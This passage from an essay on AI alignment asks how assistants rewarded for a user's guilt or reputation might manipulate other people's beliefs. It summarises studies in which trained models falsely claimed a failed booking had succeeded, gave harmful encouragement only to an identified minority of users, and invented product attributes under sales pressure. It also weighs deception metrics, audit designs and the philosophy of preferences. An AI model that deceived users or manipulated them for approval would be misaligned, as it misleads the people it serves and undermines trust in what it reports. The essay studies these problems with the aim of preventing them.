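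Those raters want a good installation, and their beliefs are only an imperfect measure of its quality. A reward for esteem is different because the observer's belief is the goal, so measuring that belief perfectly would not remove the incentive to mislead him.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In one task, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings if they heard about it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to avoid disappointing users by talking them out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

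In another task, only 2 per cent of the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. Using another model to filter the training conversations helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Ordinary training can therefore produce manipulative tactics, sometimes within a few rounds. Language models played the users, so the experiments can't show how often real people would reward such tactics.

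### Measuring deception by what the listener believes

A developer has to measure these tactics to penalise them. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) defines a speaker as deceiving a listener if the listener would have been better off acting on her original beliefs. "Better off" can mean getting a better result or having more accurate beliefs. Counting false statements isn't enough, because a true statement can mislead and a false one can correct a worse mistake.

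Fifty people rated how deceptive various conversations were. A combination of the two versions correlated with their ratings at 0.70 for a house sale, 0.48 for small talk between colleagues and 0.37 for advice on nutrition. The accuracy of the listener's beliefs predicted the ratings better than her results did.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, developed the belief version into a measure called belief misalignment:

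(listener's error at the end − listener's error at the start) / number of things the speaker said

Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it has one. If the seller's answer raises that to 90 per cent, the buyer's error rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Across 60 conversations, belief misalignment, which measures this kind of error, correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, more strongly than any of the four other measures tested.

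The researchers then used it as a penalty when training a model to sell houses. Misalignment fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model. The average task score was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53, so honesty may have made the model somewhat less successful, although scores varied widely within each group. Unlike in Omar's case, another language model estimated the listener's beliefs, and the researchers knew every relevant fact about the house.

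The formula also adds up errors across facts. If the seller lies about the garage but truthfully convinces the buyer that there is a garden, the buyer's error can rise by 0.4 on the garage and fall by 0.4 on the garden, so the total change is zero.

Neither measure would detect Ann's deception of Bob. Her silence leaves his beliefs unchanged, so his error doesn't grow and he does no worse than he would have by acting on those beliefs. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, has a broader definition that includes selective omission when a correction would plausibly change the user's understanding or decision. Telling Bob only that she had an exam the next morning would probably count. *ASSERT* leaves out intent because a transcript doesn't reveal it, whereas *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) includes intent in its formal definition. Intent also distinguishes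 the two versions of the message to Omar.

### Fixing the expectation before the assistant acts

A designer could make manipulation pointless, rather than try to detect it, by basing guilt on what Omar expected before the assistant did anything. The table compares this rule with some alternatives. As before, guilt costs Nora $10 times the relevant probability, and the assistant eventually cancels in every row.

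| What happens first | Omar's expectation now | Expectation before the assistant acted | Expectation if it had done nothing | Higher of "now" and "if it had done nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant falsely says she is too busy, and he drops from 90% to 20% | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The assistant promises that she will come, and he rises from 20% to 90% | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| A friend tells him that she is ill, and he drops from 90% to 20% | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
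| The assistant truthfully tells him that she is ill, and he drops from 90% to 20% | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Fixing the expectation in advance removes the gain from the lie in the first row. But it also lets the assistant break a promise with little penalty, because the expectation the promise created doesn't count. The rule in the last column gives sensible results for the first three rows, though someone would have to estimate what Omar would have believed without the assistant. This rule still doesn't reward an honest warning. The first and fourth rows contain the same numbers, so no rule based on those numbers alone can treat them differently.

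An assistant that works for Nora every day also has no obvious starting point. If the designer resets the expectation each morning, the assistant can lower it on Wednesday and benefit on Friday.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the general problem of people whose evaluations change, including because their beliefs change. In their example, a system can expose a user to conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but each exposure after he becomes a believer scores +100. If the system always scores by his current view, converting him is worthwhile by the third step. The system leaves him alone if it scores every step by his initial view. But if he had started as a believer, that same rule would lead the system to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changed his mind.

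Judging outcomes from a person's initial viewpoint doesn't remove every incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man whose ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. A system that serves his original ambition would push him to become a poet, and living as one would turn him against that ambition. They compare eight possible objectives, and each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing may be the only policy it allows. They add that including the person's mental state in the system's description of the world doesn't settle which mental state should be used to judge outcomes.

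### Rewarding only accurate esteem

A reward for esteem could count people's good opinion of Nora only as far as she deserves it. If she keeps 70 per cent of her appointments, the AI system would get no extra reward for persuading people that she keeps 90 per cent.

Rewarding correct reports encourages honesty when someone can check the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee whose every decision is later checked by an infallible video review. If the referee is paid for correct calls, his best policy is to say what he thinks happened. Without such a check, a training objective that depends only on behaviour can't directly reward an AI system for reporting what it believes.

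How people choose what to check can also affect whether an AI system reports truthfully. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models choose how fully to report the factors behind an answer. When the audit rule depended on the report and the models could see the payoff of each option, they overwhelmingly suppressed factors. When audits didn't depend on the report, the models overwhelmingly told the truth. In a simulation, making just 10 per cent of the auditing independent of the report led to truthful reports in 98.4 per cent of cases. If Nora's assistant decides which of her appointments people hear about, its choices need a similar check that doesn't depend on what it reports.

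People also don't always want others to have accurate beliefs. If the reward penalises any gap between Nora's reputation and the truth, and people overrate her, the assistant gains by publicising her lapses. If it penalises only underestimates, the assistant has no reason to expose her, but it still gains by advertising every good deed that people have missed. Alice, who wanted to keep her politics private, would object more to an accurate belief about them than to a mistaken one.

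### Forbidding deception

A designer could keep the belief terms and prohibit the assistant from deceiving anyone, but instructions alone may achieve little. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which AI merchants made up product attributes when under pressure to win sales. With honesty instructions in six wordings, the fabrication rate was between 43 and 93 per cent, compared with 82 to 99 per cent without any. Only a warning about a reputation penalty made a large difference, and only for the stronger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current models may do better. The house-selling experiment also suggests that training against deception works better than instructing against it.

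Even an assistant that never deceived anyone could steer beliefs by choosing which truths to tell. For example, it could remind Omar of every event Nora has missed. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that the same tactic can work on AI agents. A ban on deception that also covered selective truth would be hard to apply, because nobody can mention everything.

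A strict ban would also rule out some deception that people welcome. The woman who wants to surprise the man with flowers may need an assistant that keeps him from guessing.

### Leaving the decision to the user

The assistant could instead tell Nora that Omar seems to be counting on her and let her decide. The assistant then doesn't have to judge how much weight her guilt should get, and she may know things about their friendship that it doesn't. She may also be wrong about what Omar expects. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) asks whether an AI system should serve what a person wants or what she would want if her beliefs were accurate, and leaves the question open. Here the assistant can often avoid choosing between the two by telling Nora what it knows, such as that Omar has asked about her seat twice.

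However, an assistant rewarded for Nora's approval has an incentive to influence her decision. It could tell her that Omar won't mind, which would spare her guilt and earn it a good rating. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that designers govern how a system changes people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and aren't manipulated into them. This would protect Nora better than relying on her approval alone, but reflective endorsement is difficult to measure.

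Her judgement also doesn't protect Omar. Ann would happily approve a message that kept Bob uninformed, and the people who set a machine's dial to maximise profit fully controlled how honest it was.

### Should these preferences count?

Some philosophers would exclude certain preferences about beliefs altogether, rather than look for ways to satisfy them without manipulation. In the 1970s, Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's personal preferences, which concern what they get themselves, from their external preferences, which concern what others get. He argued that a government adding up its citizens' preferences should ignore the external ones. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their support gives the swimmers' interests extra weight just because other people admire the swimmers.

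Guilt can cause similar double counting. A system that served both Tipper and her driver would count his wish for $10 once as his own preference and again through her guilt. A driver who expected a small tip would get less weight, even if he needed the money more.

The wish for esteem is harder to classify. Nora's wish to be thought reliable is about her own life, but it depends on other people's standards. Dworkin recognised that personal preferences can depend on external ones in this way. If a man's neighbours admire people who shun a minority, counting his wish for their esteem indirectly counts their prejudice too.

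John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, excluded a narrower set of preferences, the antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian concern for others rests on goodwill, so it can't require anyone to help satisfy someone else's ill will. By this test, guilt and the wish to be trusted clearly count, but a wish to see a rival humiliated does not. Esteem is comparative, so a wish to be admired may or may not count, depending on whether the person wants to do well or wants others to look worse.

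The main argument against excluding esteem is that being respected is part of a person's own good. Thomas Nagel gave the example of a man whose friends despise him behind his back while treating him politely. Many people think his life is going worse than he realises, even if he never finds out. If so, what others think of him affects his interests directly, not only through how they treat him.

This reply seems convincing for an assistant that works for one person. Dworkin's argument is about weighing citizens' claims against one another, and it would be odd for Nora's assistant to ignore her guilt because it concerns Omar. But an interest in being respected doesn't give anyone a right to gain respect by deceit. Nagel's example suggests that manufactured respect is worth less, since the man's friends already pretend convincingly to respect him.

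Brennan and Pettit add that people can't give esteem on request, because it is a judgement they form from what they observe, and that someone who is obviously seeking it tends to lose it. If Omar knows that an assistant writes Nora's apologies to protect her reputation, he will learn little about her from a graceful apology. This limits what a system that openly seeks esteem can achieve, but it also gives the system an incentive to hide what it is doing.

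### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant follow the ideal of a good assistant, with standards that everyone affected helps negotiate, rather than its user's preferences. Omar would then have a say, which he lacks if the assistant serves only Nora's preferences. One plausible standard is that an assistant may keep its user's affairs private but may not mislead other people about them. Under this standard, Ann's assistant wouldn't have to mention the later exam date to Bob, but it couldn't tell him there wasn't one.

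Norms already contain a lot of information about what people expect. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm partly as a rule that people prefer to follow if they expect that enough others follow it and think they should too. Where a 5-dollar tip is customary, most drivers expect about 5 dollars, so a passenger who follows the custom rarely disappoints anyone and doesn't need to guess what her driver is thinking. One assistant can change Omar's mind with a single message, but it can't change a custom that way.

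But a norm reflects what people typically expect. If this driver has good reason to expect $10, perhaps because Tipper promised it, the customary tip is the wrong amount, and she needs a second norm about promises. Norms can also include the prejudices that worried Dworkin. A system that serves millions of people could also change a custom unintentionally. If assistants everywhere cancel at the last minute, people will stop relying on acceptances, and cancelling will no longer break a norm.

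Many norms also require an assistant to know what people believe. It can't follow "warn people who are counting on you" or "don't embarrass a colleague in public" without working out who is counting on Nora and who has already seen Priya's mistake. A designer who relies on norms therefore still has to model beliefs. But an assistant that follows norms uses its estimate of Omar's expectation to decide what Nora owes him, and gains nothing by changing that expectation.
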